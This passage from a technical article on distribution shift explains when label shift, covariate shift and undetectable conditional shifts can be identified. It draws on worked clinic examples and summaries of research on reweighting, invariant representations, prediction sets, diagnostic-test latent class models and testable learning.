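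The difficulty here is a lack of overlap between source and target, not an undetectable conditional shift. None of the target inputs occurs in the source, so they cannot be a mixture of the source classes, and a consistency test with enough data would reject label shift. Ben-David and colleagues remark that one can easily restore overlap by giving each missing point a very small probability in the source. The difficulty is then the number of labels needed. If the even points together make up one in a million source examples, covariate shift makes their labels identifiable, but the algorithm needs about a million labels to see even one of them.

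The argument about error rates also applies to undetectable conditional shifts. Flipping everyone's binary label in a target population leaves the inputs unchanged, so any classifier's error rates in the original and flipped populations add up to 100%. If the labels in world A are flipped, for example, the prevalence is 60% and the clinic's classifier is right 22% of the time instead of 78%. If every labeling is possible, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, even when the target inputs are an exact mixture of the source classes.

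### Where reweighting helps and where it harms

A common approach to domain adaptation is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs, then train on the weighted examples. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with identical data in which this approach has opposite effects.

Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, and the classifiers are again cutoffs. Without reweighting, the best cutoff is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the source. Reweighting puts all the weight on that tenth, where every label is 1, and so moves the cutoff to 1.

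| Target labels | Target error without reweighting | Target error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

This is hard to detect from the quantities in the error bound. The distance d is 0.9 in both tasks, and λ is 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Someone who knew that covariate shift held would be right to reweight, because only the first task satisfies it. To prove the theorem for a small λ, Ben-David and colleagues make both labelings satisfy covariate shift, so knowing that it holds no longer identifies the task. They do this by placing the source and target inputs above 0.9 on alternating points, as in the previous construction. They can then make λ as small as desired by narrowing the top interval.

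In both tasks, a consistency test would reject label shift, because no mixture of the source classes lies entirely above 0.9. The rejection would not help the algorithm decide whether to reweight.

### Identifiable answers that need very large samples

Under covariate shift, the target labels are identifiable if the source covers every input that occurs in the target. Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that learning can still be impractical. They assumed covariate shift, a strong relationship between the source and target distributions, and a small hypothesis class containing a classifier that makes no errors on the target. Even so, the total number of examples an algorithm needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

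One way to express a strong relationship is the weight ratio, which Redko and colleagues define as the smallest value of

source probability of a set / target probability of the same set

over a chosen collection of sets. A ratio of 1/2 means that each of these sets is at least half as common in the source as in the target.

An example shows why the number of possible inputs matters. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, a random half in class 1 and the rest in class 0. The source draws uniformly from all of them, while the target draws uniformly from only one class. The algorithm has to work out which class that is, so it only needs to choose between "always 1" and "always 0", one of which makes no errors on the target. Covariate shift holds, and every target input is half as common in the source as in the target.

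The data provide almost no information until a target input matches a labeled source input. With a million possible inputs, the expected number of matches is the product of the two sample sizes divided by a million. The chance of any match is therefore at most 1% with 100 source labels and 100 target inputs, and it takes about 1,000 of each to expect one match. With a trillion possible inputs, it would take about a million of each.

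Because only the product of the two sample sizes matters, more unlabeled target inputs can make up for fewer source labels. In this example, 20 source labels and 50,000 target inputs also give one expected coincidence. Ben-David and Urner similarly prove that, in several settings, the large sample can consist mostly of unlabeled target inputs, with only as many source labels as ordinary learning requires. That number depends on the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For cutoffs, the VC dimension is 1.

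Unlabeled data help less when there is no shift. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) found that without shift, unlabeled data cannot improve worst-case guarantees on sample size except under very strong assumptions. Under covariate shift, the algorithm can also use the target inputs to tell which source labels matter.

No shift is undetectable in the million-input example. Covariate shift and label shift both hold, and enough data would give the answer.

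With images, though, an exact coincidence practically never happens. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, almost any set of labels is compatible with covariate shift. An algorithm then has to assume that nearby inputs share a label. Ben-David and Urner use a margin condition of this kind, under which a classifier gives the same label to all inputs within a small ball. The difficulty then depends on the number of small regions rather than the number of inputs, but the number of regions also grows quickly with dimension. A grid with cells 0.1 wide divides a unit interval into 10 cells and a six-dimensional unit cube into a million.

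### Matching representations with swapped classes

The error bound also inspired many deep-learning methods that train a neural network to turn inputs into features, called a representation. The network is trained so that a classifier using these features makes few source errors and the source and target features are hard to tell apart. Often, a second network is trained to distinguish source from target features, and the first is adjusted until the second fails. This training makes the source error and d small, but not necessarily λ.

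*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which such a method achieves both of its goals and still gets every target label wrong. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that gives label 1 to exactly the inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either population.

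Now let the representation add 1 to each source input and subtract 1 from each target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the source has label 1 above 1/2, and the target has label 1 below 1/2. Any classifier that uses these features gets each value right in exactly one of the two populations, so

source error + target error = 100%.

A classifier with no source errors is wrong about every target input. The representation has raised λ from 0 to 1.

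In the feature space, this is an undetectable conditional shift. The target features are an equal mixture of the source classes' feature distributions, as in the source, but the classes are swapped. On the original inputs, a consistency test would easily reject label shift because the source and target do not overlap. An engineer who tests only the aligned features would therefore miss the change.

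A different representation, mapping each target input x to 2 − x, would have matched the features just as well and made the labels agree too. Unlabeled data cannot show which of the two alignments is right.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method of this kind when the label is a fixed function of the input:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²,

provided that D_labels is at least as large as D_features. Both quantities are Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. D_labels compares the class priors of the two populations, and D_features compares their features. If the prevalence is 20% in the source and 60% in the target and the features match perfectly, the two errors must add up to at least 6.2%.

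A simpler argument gives a much stronger bound in this case. If the features have the same distribution in both populations, the classifier flags the same share of people in each. Its error rate in each population is at least the difference between that share and the prevalence there, so the two error rates add up to at least 60% − 20% = 40%.

Both bounds describe a limit of the method rather than missing information. They apply even if label shift holds and the classes are perfectly separated. In that case, the original classifier would make no errors in either population, and the black-box estimator would recover the new prevalence. Forcing the features to match causes the errors. The bounds are also uninformative about the swapped classes, because the priors there are equal, which makes the lower bound zero.

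Zhao and colleagues tried a well-known method of this type on three digit datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class frequencies differ. In all four source-target pairs they tested, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theorem, but the digits also look different across the datasets, so the unequal class frequencies may not explain the whole decline.

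### Prediction sets that have to cover two populations

A classifier can return a prediction set, a list of plausible labels for the input, instead of a single label. Han and colleagues study sets that should contain the true label at least 90% of the time within every class. Returning every label would always meet this requirement but would be useless. They use a score s(x, c) that measures how badly label c fits input x, and the set contains every label whose score is at or below that label's threshold. The right threshold for a class depends on the scores of its members in the target data, and an observer without target labels cannot identify those members.

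Their Proposition 2 quantifies the loss from not knowing the threshold. Suppose that 10% of the X-rays in a clinic show an unusual pattern that fits pneumonia poorly according to the score. In one possible population, 10% of patients have pneumonia, all with ordinary X-rays. In the other, the patients with unusual X-rays all have pneumonia too, so the prevalence is 20%. The X-rays have the same distribution in both populations, but the second needs a higher threshold for pneumonia.

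A rule that works without target labels behaves in the same way in both. In the second population, half of the pneumonia patients have unusual X-rays. To cover 90% of all pneumonia patients, the rule must list pneumonia for at least 80% of the unusual X-rays, even if it lists it for every ordinary one. In the first population, all of these extra entries are wrong, and they add at least 0.08 labels to the average set. In general, the cost is

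β = m (θ − α) / θ,

where m is the share of inputs in the unusual region, θ is the share of the class that lies there in the second population, and α is the permitted miss rate. The construction requires θ to be greater than α. Randomizing the rule does not avoid the cost.

The proposition concerns an undetectable conditional shift only when the target inputs are a mixture of linearly independent source classes. In that case, at most one of the two populations satisfies label shift, so at least one has an undetectable conditional shift. If the target inputs are not such a mixture, a consistency test would reject label shift in both populations, but the threshold would still be unknown.

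Another of their constructions is always undetectable. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both source and target. In the source, the label is independent of the input. In the target, the probability of class c is

1/2 + a (1/2 − x),

where a is a small positive or negative number. The input distribution never changes, but the sign of a affects the threshold. Han and colleagues use this to show how many target labels an observer needs. Estimating the threshold to within ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error requires four times as many. For K classes at once, with labels collected separately for each class, the total is proportional to K log K / ε². Target labels thus turn a quantity that was not identifiable into one that an observer can estimate at a predictable cost.

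### Coverage in action recognition and images

Han and colleagues then measured how well source thresholds carry over to real changes in the data. The first three tests use recordings of people's movements from the NTU collection. The classifier has to recognize actions performed by new people, filmed from new angles, or recorded with the different sensor used in the N-UCLA collection. The other tests use images, and the change is either noise added to photographs or a switch from clip art or sketches to real pictures.

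In each table cell, the left figure uses a single threshold for all classes, and the right figure uses a separate threshold for each class. Source labels determine both kinds of threshold, and the intended coverage is 90%.

| Change | Classes | Overall coverage | Coverage in the weakest tenth of classes | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
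| New camera angles | 60 | 92.4% → 92.8% | 82.6% → 89.7% | 4.17 → 5.21 |
| New sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Noisy photographs | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

Good overall coverage can hide a class that the prediction sets usually miss. In the move from clip art to photographs, the single threshold covers 98.1% of all inputs but only 19.2% of the worst class. Separate thresholds raise that class's coverage to 86.4%. They make almost no difference with the new sensor. In the move from sketches to photographs, they nearly triple the size of the sets and lower coverage in the weakest tenth of classes. Han and colleagues note that one cannot predict which of these outcomes will occur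 from the source thresholds alone.

Under label shift, separate thresholds for each class should keep working, because the scores within each class keep their distribution. In a simulation of pure label shift, the worst class's coverage stayed between 88.7% and 89.2%. The failure with the new sensor is therefore strong evidence of a conditional shift. It is not evidence that the shift is undetectable, because a new sensor may well leave traces in the raw recordings that a consistency test would find.

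Some of the apparent shortfall in the weakest classes is noise, because a few classes will do badly by chance in any finite test. In a separate experiment with new people, thresholds based on all the available target labels reached 83.6% in the weakest tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for source thresholds. So the change of people accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points by which the source thresholds missed 90%.

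A small number of target labels did not help in that experiment. With 19 labels per class, ordinary target thresholds reached 75.7% in the weakest tenth of classes and produced larger sets than the source thresholds. They began to outperform the source thresholds at about 42 labels per class, or roughly 2,500 in total.

A guarantee for every class requires larger sets. Han and colleagues set each class's threshold to one of the scores of its labeled target examples, chosen so that all 60 thresholds are high enough with 95% probability. If a class has fewer than 74 labels, none of its scores is high enough, so the method includes that class in every set. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target thresholds, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large.

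Rare classes increase the number of labels needed when labels arrive in random order. With 345 classes, the method needs 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. In a simulation where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, drawing that many examples at random left an average of 59% of the classes without a usable threshold.

### Average cases instead of worst cases

An impossibility theorem shows that every algorithm fails on at least one population, but such populations may be rare, so Han and colleagues do not claim that label-free methods fail on every shift. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that worst-case analyses give too much weight to hard but rare cases, and they measure average difficulty instead.

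They start from a probability distribution over possible combinations of source inputs, target inputs and a labeling rule that both populations share. This makes every case a covariate shift. After seeing the data, the best algorithm gives each target input its most probable label. The proposed measure of hardness, posterior target label uncertainty, is

U = Σ_x q(x) H(x),

where H(x) is the entropy of the label of x given the data. With two classes, U is 0 if the data determine every target label and 1 bit if every label is a coin toss. For two classes, every algorithm has an expected error of at least

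U²/4 + e²,

where e is the expected error of the best algorithm.

In one example, the target inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the boundary between the two classes is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. If the source contains only inputs below −1 and above 1, its labels give no information about the boundary. The best guess is to place the boundary at 0, which misclassifies 25% of target inputs on average. U is 0.72 bits, which implies an error of at least 19%.

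If the source extends inward to −1/2 and 1/2, its labels reveal the exact boundary half of the time. In the other half of cases, the average error is 12.5% and U is 0.36 bits, so the overall average error is about 6%. Both versions are difficult because of a lack of overlap, as with the odd and even points.

Another example shows that a lack of overlap can be harmless. The source inputs lie on one vertical line segment and the target inputs on another, whose height varies. The class boundary always passes through the midpoints of both segments. An algorithm can therefore locate the boundary from the target inputs, and it needs only one source label to tell which side belongs to which class. With enough data, the best algorithm makes no errors, although the task looks difficult or impossible by the other measures that Dong and colleagues compare.

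The same averaging makes sense for undetectable conditional shifts, outside the covariate shift setting. Suppose the clinic gives worlds A, B and C equal probability. The average probability of illness is then 17% at a low score, 47% at a mid score and 69% at a high score. The clinic's current classifier has the highest average accuracy, 71%. If the clinic knew which world it was in, it could use the best classifier for that world and average 76%. Not knowing lowers average accuracy by about 5 points, which is much less alarming than the coin toss in the worst case.

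This depends on the probabilities the clinic assigns to the worlds. If it gave world B a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each, the probability of illness at a mid score would be 61%, and the best classifier would label mid scores as ill too. Unlabeled patients would not change these probabilities, so the clinic would have to base them on something else, such as its experience of earlier outbreaks.

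## Extra data and assumptions that expose some of these shifts

In the three-score example, the clinic has only one pool of target patients and one score per patient, so any probability of illness at each score fits the data. More measurements per patient, more populations and narrower assumptions about the change can each rule out some of these possibilities.

### Two tests in two populations

Suppose the clinic gives every patient a second test, and nobody knows the error rates of either test. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that doctors can still work out both tests' error rates if they give both tests to the same people in two populations. The doctors don't need a reference standard, meaning a procedure that reveals the true diagnosis. They do need three assumptions:

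- The prevalence differs between the two populations.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations.
- The tests are conditionally independent. Among ill people, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other, and the same is true among healthy people.

The two tests sort the people in each population into four groups: positive on both tests, only on the first, only on the second, or on neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population supplies three free numbers, and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain the same count for other designs in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. The table assumes conditional independence throughout.

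| Design | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations, different error rates in each | 6 | 10 |
| Two tests, two populations, same error rates | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

The information comes from how often the tests agree. If they are conditionally independent, they can agree more often than chance only because both respond to the illness. With θ for the prevalence and J for a test's sensitivity plus specificity minus one,

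share positive on both − (share positive on test 1) × (share positive on test 2) = θ(1 − θ) J_1 J_2.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine test.

| Population | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Neither positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district, 555 people | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium, 1,322 people | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

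The estimated prevalence is 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test misses an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Hui and Walter compared these miss rates with results from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, among whom the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. The rates agree well, but those patients came from the sanatorium study. The school district had only about 15 cases, too few to show whether the tests miss more infections there.

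Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) note in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* that having as many free numbers as unknowns does not guarantee a unique answer. Here there are two answers, and in the second the prevalences are 97.3% and 28.3% and both tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. The second population adds no information if the two prevalences are equal, and Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly even if the prevalences are only similar.

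The second assumption, equal error rates, is a label shift assumption about the test results, so the method still relies on label shift, but between two target populations instead of between source and target. If two clinics install the same new scanner and it changes the classifier's error rates equally in both, the method can estimate the new rates. If only one clinic installs it, the error rates differ, but the six equations may still have a plausible solution, and there is no seventh equation to check it.

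### Three measurements in one population

With three conditionally independent tests, one population is enough, and error rates don't have to match those of any other population. Let T_i be 1 if test i is positive and 0 if it is negative, and let μ_i be the share of people who test positive. Then

E[(T_i − μ_i)(T_j − μ_j)] = θ(1 − θ) J_i J_j for each pair of tests,

E[(T_1 − μ_1)(T_2 − μ_2)(T_3 − μ_3)] = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) J_1 J_2 J_3.

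If we square the three-way quantity and divide it by the product of the three pairwise quantities, the error rates cancel, leaving (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ)). This ratio determines the prevalence θ, except that it cannot distinguish θ from 1 − θ.

Suppose the clinic adds two such tests. Each is correct for 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people, but the clinic doesn't know these rates. The four worlds, which had identical scores, now produce different data.

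| World | Classifier and test 2 | Tests 2 and 3 | All three | Ratio | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.072 | 0.086 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 40% |
| B | 0.048 | 0.086 | −0.006 | 0.17 | 60% |
| C | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.013 | 2.25 | 20% |
| D | −0.126 | 0.076 | 0.030 | 0.76 | 70% |

Worlds A and B have the same ratio because 40% and 60% are equally far from 50%. The sign of the three-way quantity distinguishes them, provided that the tests are better than chance. In world D, the classifier correlates negatively with both other tests, so a clinic that trusts those two tests to be better than chance would learn that its classifier is worse than chance.

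Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extend this idea to machine-learning models with any number of classes. They assume that an input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the class, and that the model's loss is a sum of one term per view, apart from a term that does not depend on the label. For each view v, the matrix M_v records the average output for every class. With π for the class priors and h_v for the vector of outputs from view v, the average product of three outputs is

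E[h_1(a) h_2(b) h_3(c)] = Σ_j π_j M_1(a,j) M_2(b,j) M_3(c,j).

Unlabeled inputs determine the left side. Tensor decomposition then recovers the matrices and the priors, which give the model's average loss in the target. The method needs no source data, so the class-conditional distributions may have changed in any way that keeps the views independent. The number of target inputs it needs grows with the number of classes and with the inverse square of the permitted error, but not with the dimension of the input. It needs more inputs when a class is rare or when two classes produce similar outputs.

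Unlabeled data still don't determine which class is which. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a model trained to distinguish images of 0 from images of 1, where the definitions of the two digits swap after training. Their method estimates the lowest loss that any renaming of the classes would give. This is the true loss only if the model's outputs still match the right classes on average.

They tested the method on images assembled from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. This made the three views independent given the digit. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and then changed the brightness pattern of another 10,000. The estimated loss stayed accurate across the whole range of distortion. Retraining the model with the method made it worse than the original under small distortions but much more robust under large ones.

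An ordinary picture of a digit would probably not satisfy the independence assumption, because someone may write a 4 with an open or a closed top, and that choice affects every part of the image. Steinhardt and Liang show that independence within each subtype can be enough if the outputs distinguish the subtypes. They leave open whether the loss is identifiable when the views are only approximately independent.

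### When tests make the same mistakes

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the Hui–Walter method to classifiers on unlabeled data streams. But classifiers trained on the same images may well fail on the same images, and medical tests have a similar problem. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out that severe cases are often easier for every test to detect. Tests that rely on the same biological mechanism also tend to err together, and another infection can cause false positives on several tests at once.

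Suppose that in world A with its three tests, 18% of ill people have a mild form of the illness that tests 2 and 3 cannot distinguish from good health. These two tests each flag only 20% of mild cases but 93% of the others, so each still detects 80% of ill people overall. The classifier detects 60% of both kinds. A clinic that assumed conditional independence would get the following results.

| | True value | Estimate |
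|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 40% | 33% |
| Sensitivity of classifier | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity of classifier | 90% | 85% |
| Sensitivity of tests 2 and 3 | 80% | 93% |
| Specificity of tests 2 and 3 | 80% | 80% |

The estimates exactly reproduce the shares of all eight possible result patterns, but they are wrong because they treat the mild cases as healthy. The same error made milder illness undetectable from a single score. The eight shares provide only seven free numbers, and the clinic needs all of them to estimate its seven unknowns, so it has none left to check the fit.

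A fourth test leaves six equations for checking, but they are of limited help. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) reports on 504,000 simulated data sets with four tests, two of which were correlated among ill people. A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivities of the correlated tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people per data set, this fell to about 5%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

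The usual checks found some misfit in 65% to 74% of the data sets, depending on the check. They flagged the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests 50% to 65% of the time. The independence model tends to fit whichever pair agrees most often, which is usually the correlated pair. Its other estimates have to shift to fit that pair, so the misfit appears elsewhere.

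One can add a term for the dependence between two tests, but each term adds another unknown. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure whether it exists, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. However, *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common models of dependence give substantially different estimates and are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

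### Several unlabeled populations

Differences in prevalence can be informative even without a second test. In *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift*, Roberts, Mani and colleagues (2022) consider several unlabeled populations that differ only by label shift. Their intuition is that inputs whose frequencies rise and fall together across them belong to the same class. For example, someone who noticed that caterpillars are common exactly where butterflies are common could link the two, although they look nothing alike.

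Suppose one clinic has the score distribution (0.58, 0.22, 0.20) and another has (0.46, 0.24, 0.30). If both populations are mixtures of the same two classes, these distributions lie on the line that connects the two class distributions. The data determine this line, but any two points on it could be the class distributions, as long as both clinics' distributions lie between them.

Roberts and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that every class has an anchor region, a set of inputs that only this class produces. In the example, this assumption places the two class-conditional distributions at the ends of the line, at (0.82, 0.18, 0) for healthy people and (0, 0.317, 0.683) for ill people, so low scores occur only among healthy people and high scores only among ill people. The estimated prevalences would then be 29% and 44%. If the clinics' patients have the source class-conditional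 distributions, the true prevalences are 20% and 40%, and the estimates are wrong because every score occurs in both classes.

Roberts and colleagues prove that, when the anchor-region assumption is true, the class priors of every population and the probability of each class given an input are identifiable, up to the names of the classes. The result also requires that the number of classes is known, that there are at least as many populations as classes, and that the populations' prior vectors are linearly independent. For discrete inputs, the problem is mathematically the same as finding topics in a collection of documents. Populations correspond to documents, inputs to words, and classes to topics, and an anchor region corresponds to a word that appears in only one topic.

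One method for images trains a network to predict which population an image came from. In theory, the network gives all images in an anchor region the same prediction, so each region shows up as a tight cluster.

In two-class problems, a weaker condition than an anchor region, called irreducibility, is often enough. One distribution is irreducible with respect to another if it cannot be written as a mixture that includes a positive share of the other. When the clinic trusted only the source distribution of ill people, the scores were consistent with any prevalence up to 50%. If the healthy distribution is irreducible with respect to the ill one, the prevalence must be exactly 50%. The condition fails in worlds A and C, where the true prevalence is 40% and 20%, respectively.

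Suppose every target class has an anchor region, a set of inputs that only that class produces. This assumption rules out most of the shifts built by mixing the source classes, because the mixing matrix T can then only rename the classes. The assumption fails if a third of ill people come to resemble healthy people, since the healthy class no longer has any inputs of its own. But unlabeled inputs aren't enough to confirm that the anchor regions still exist. If they existed before the change, a method that relies on them would return the old classes and count a third of the ill as healthy.

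Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, use related conditions for a target that contains one new class, such as a new disease, while the old classes keep their distributions. They prove that the priors are identifiable only if there is a region that the new class never enters and in which the old classes remain distinguishable. This condition is not sufficient. For example, the target scores (0.42, 0.21, 0.37) fit two explanations:

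- A new disease that produces only low scores affects 24% of patients, and 59% have the old illness.
- A new disease that produces only high scores affects 12% of patients, and 33% have the old illness.

One sufficient condition is that each old class has an anchor region where the new class never occurs. Another is that the new class produces only inputs that never occurred in the source. Both satisfy the necessary condition.

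### Learning from how earlier populations differed

Labeled data from several source populations can show how classes tend to change. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables generate each input, and that some of these variables cause the label while others are effects of it, such as a saddle in a picture of a horse. The relations among the variables may differ between populations, but only through a small number of parameters. The target must also follow the same pattern as the sources. They prove that, under these and some further conditions, the target's joint distribution of inputs and labels is identifiable.

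One of the further conditions is a strong form of linear independence. In its simplest version, no combination of two possible distributions for one class may equal a combination of possible distributions for the others. World B violates it, because

3 × (0.30, 0.267, 0.433) − 2 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

The left side combines the new and old distributions of ill people, and the right side is the distribution of healthy people. The condition therefore excludes, by assumption, the mixing shifts of the earlier sections. Labeled sources might make the condition more or less plausible, but unlabeled target inputs cannot establish that the next change will satisfy it.

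The theorem also requires many sources, with at least 2n + 1 sufficiently different populations for n hidden variables, and more if the variables depend on each other. The two image benchmarks in the paper have only four populations each, including the target. On one benchmark, the method beat the best earlier method by about 1 percentage point on average. This improvement is evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't test the theorem's conditions.

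### Changes of a known form

With only one source, an observer can instead restrict the mathematical form of the change. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, allow each class to undergo its own location-scale change, in which every feature x becomes

w_y x + b_y.

A new scanner that brightened all images of one class or increased their contrast would cause a change of this form. Zhang and colleagues estimate the shifts, the scales and the new priors together by matching the transformed and reweighted source inputs to the target inputs. Their uniqueness result requires a linear independence condition like the one above.

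Whether the condition holds depends on the shapes of the class distributions. In the Gaussian scenario of Vaz and colleagues, suppose the mean of the target negatives has moved from 0 to 1, while the positives stay at 2 and make up 60% of people. An observer with enough data can recover the two normal components and their shares, which rules out the label shift estimate of 80%. But a location change could have moved either class to either component, so the share of positives could be 60% or 40%. If the negatives' mean moves to 2, the two components merge and the observer can no longer recover even their shares.

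The ambiguity disappears if the classes have distributions of different shapes. For example, if the negatives are normal and the positives exponential, shifting and stretching one can never produce the other, so the observer can attribute each component of the target distribution to the right class. This works only if the change preserves both shapes.

The form of the change can also depend on an observed background variable. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes a sparse joint shift in which the label and the background change together, but one combination of the two is missing from the source. In one example, the source has landbirds photographed on land and on water but waterbirds only on land, while the target also has waterbirds on water.

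For pictures with a land background, the source data include both classes, so ordinary label shift methods apply. For pictures with a water background, the source data include only landbirds, so the task in the target is to learn from one known class and an unlabeled mixture. Without a further condition such as irreducibility, the inputs only bound the share of waterbirds in that mixture. Ying and colleagues also suggest the method for images from two hospitals, with patients grouped by sex or age. The assumption would then rule out a new scanner that changes the images within those groups.

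### Testable learning

An algorithm can test whether its classifier is safe to use on the target instead of assuming that the target resembles the source. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a learner that receives labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs, then either outputs a classifier or refuses. If it outputs one, the classifier must have low target error with high probability. The learner must also output a classifier, with high probability, when source and target have the same input distribution, which rules out a learner that always refuses.

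For example, suppose a learner must choose a cutoff on a blood test. In the source, everyone with a value below 48 is healthy, everyone above 52 is ill, and nobody falls in between, so any cutoff between 48 and 52 fits the labels. If the same unknown cutoff is correct in both populations and 2% of target patients have values in the gap, any cutoff in the gap has a target error of at most 2%, and the learner can accept. If 40% of target patients fall in the gap, it should refuse. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for harder cases, including linear classifiers with many normally distributed features.

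The learner can use unlabeled data to check how many patients fall in the gap, but not whether one cutoff is correct in both populations. If no classifier is perfect in both populations, the guarantee becomes a bound that grows with λ, the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier can achieve. The learner cannot determine λ from unlabeled data.

In the earlier shift that left the scores unchanged, the prevalence doubled and half of the ill came to score like healthy people. A testable learner would have to accept, because the input distributions are identical. Among cutoffs on the score, λ is 16% + 32% = 48%, but it would be 32% if nothing had changed, and the clinic can't tell which figure applies. The learner would have to accept even if the two classes swapped labels, so that a perfect classifier became wrong every time.

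### What target labels add

Diagnoses for some target patients provide the missing information directly. In the three-score example, the share of ill people at each score differs between the four worlds.

| Score | Share of patients | Ill in world A | Ill in world B | Ill in world C | Ill in world D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% | 9% | 39% | 4% | 100% |
| Mid | 24% | 50% | 67% | 25% | 100% |
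| High | 30% | 80% | 87% | 40% | 0% |

Among 50 patients with high scores, the clinic would expect to find about 40 ill people in world A, 43 in world B and 20 in world C. These labels would clearly separate world C from the other two but hardly distinguish A from B. Labels for patients with low scores would separate world B from the other two, since 39% of these patients are ill in world B but only 9% in world A and 4% in world C.

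Labels for patients at one score determine only one of the three unknown probabilities, the probability of illness at that score. If the clinic learned that exactly 80% of high-score patients are ill and had no other labels, the prevalence could still be anywhere from 24% to 94%, and so could the classifier's accuracy. A clinic faces this problem if it confirms diagnoses only for the patients its classifier flags. With enough labels at all three scores, it would know the whole joint distribution and need no assumption about the shift. The 2026 lower bound for prediction sets would no longer apply, because it covers only rules that use no target labels.

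The labels must use the definition of illness that the clinic cares about. If doctors have broadened the diagnostic criteria, labels assigned under the new criteria will reveal the change, but labels assigned under the old criteria will show that label shift still holds.

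## Experiments with the target labels withheld

Researchers test what a label-free method misses by using target data whose labels they already have. They hide the labels from the method, then use them to score it. Such an experiment can measure how often the method fails on the tested shifts, but not how often those shifts occur in deployment, because the researchers chose which shifts to test.

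The choice of which shifts to include in a benchmark can affect the results more than the choice of detection method. Suppose a detector catches every shift that changes the input distribution and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when that distribution is unchanged. It detects 100% of the shifts in a benchmark where every shift changes the input distribution, but 52.5% in one where half of the shifts leave it unchanged.

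Researchers can also use the withheld target labels when they choose a method's settings. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of domain adaptation methods, compared stopping training at the best accuracy on source data with stopping at the best accuracy on target data. The choice changed target accuracy by about 2 percentage points on images and 8 on tabular data. A deployed system has no target labels, so it can use only the first of these rules.

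### Drift detectors on data streams

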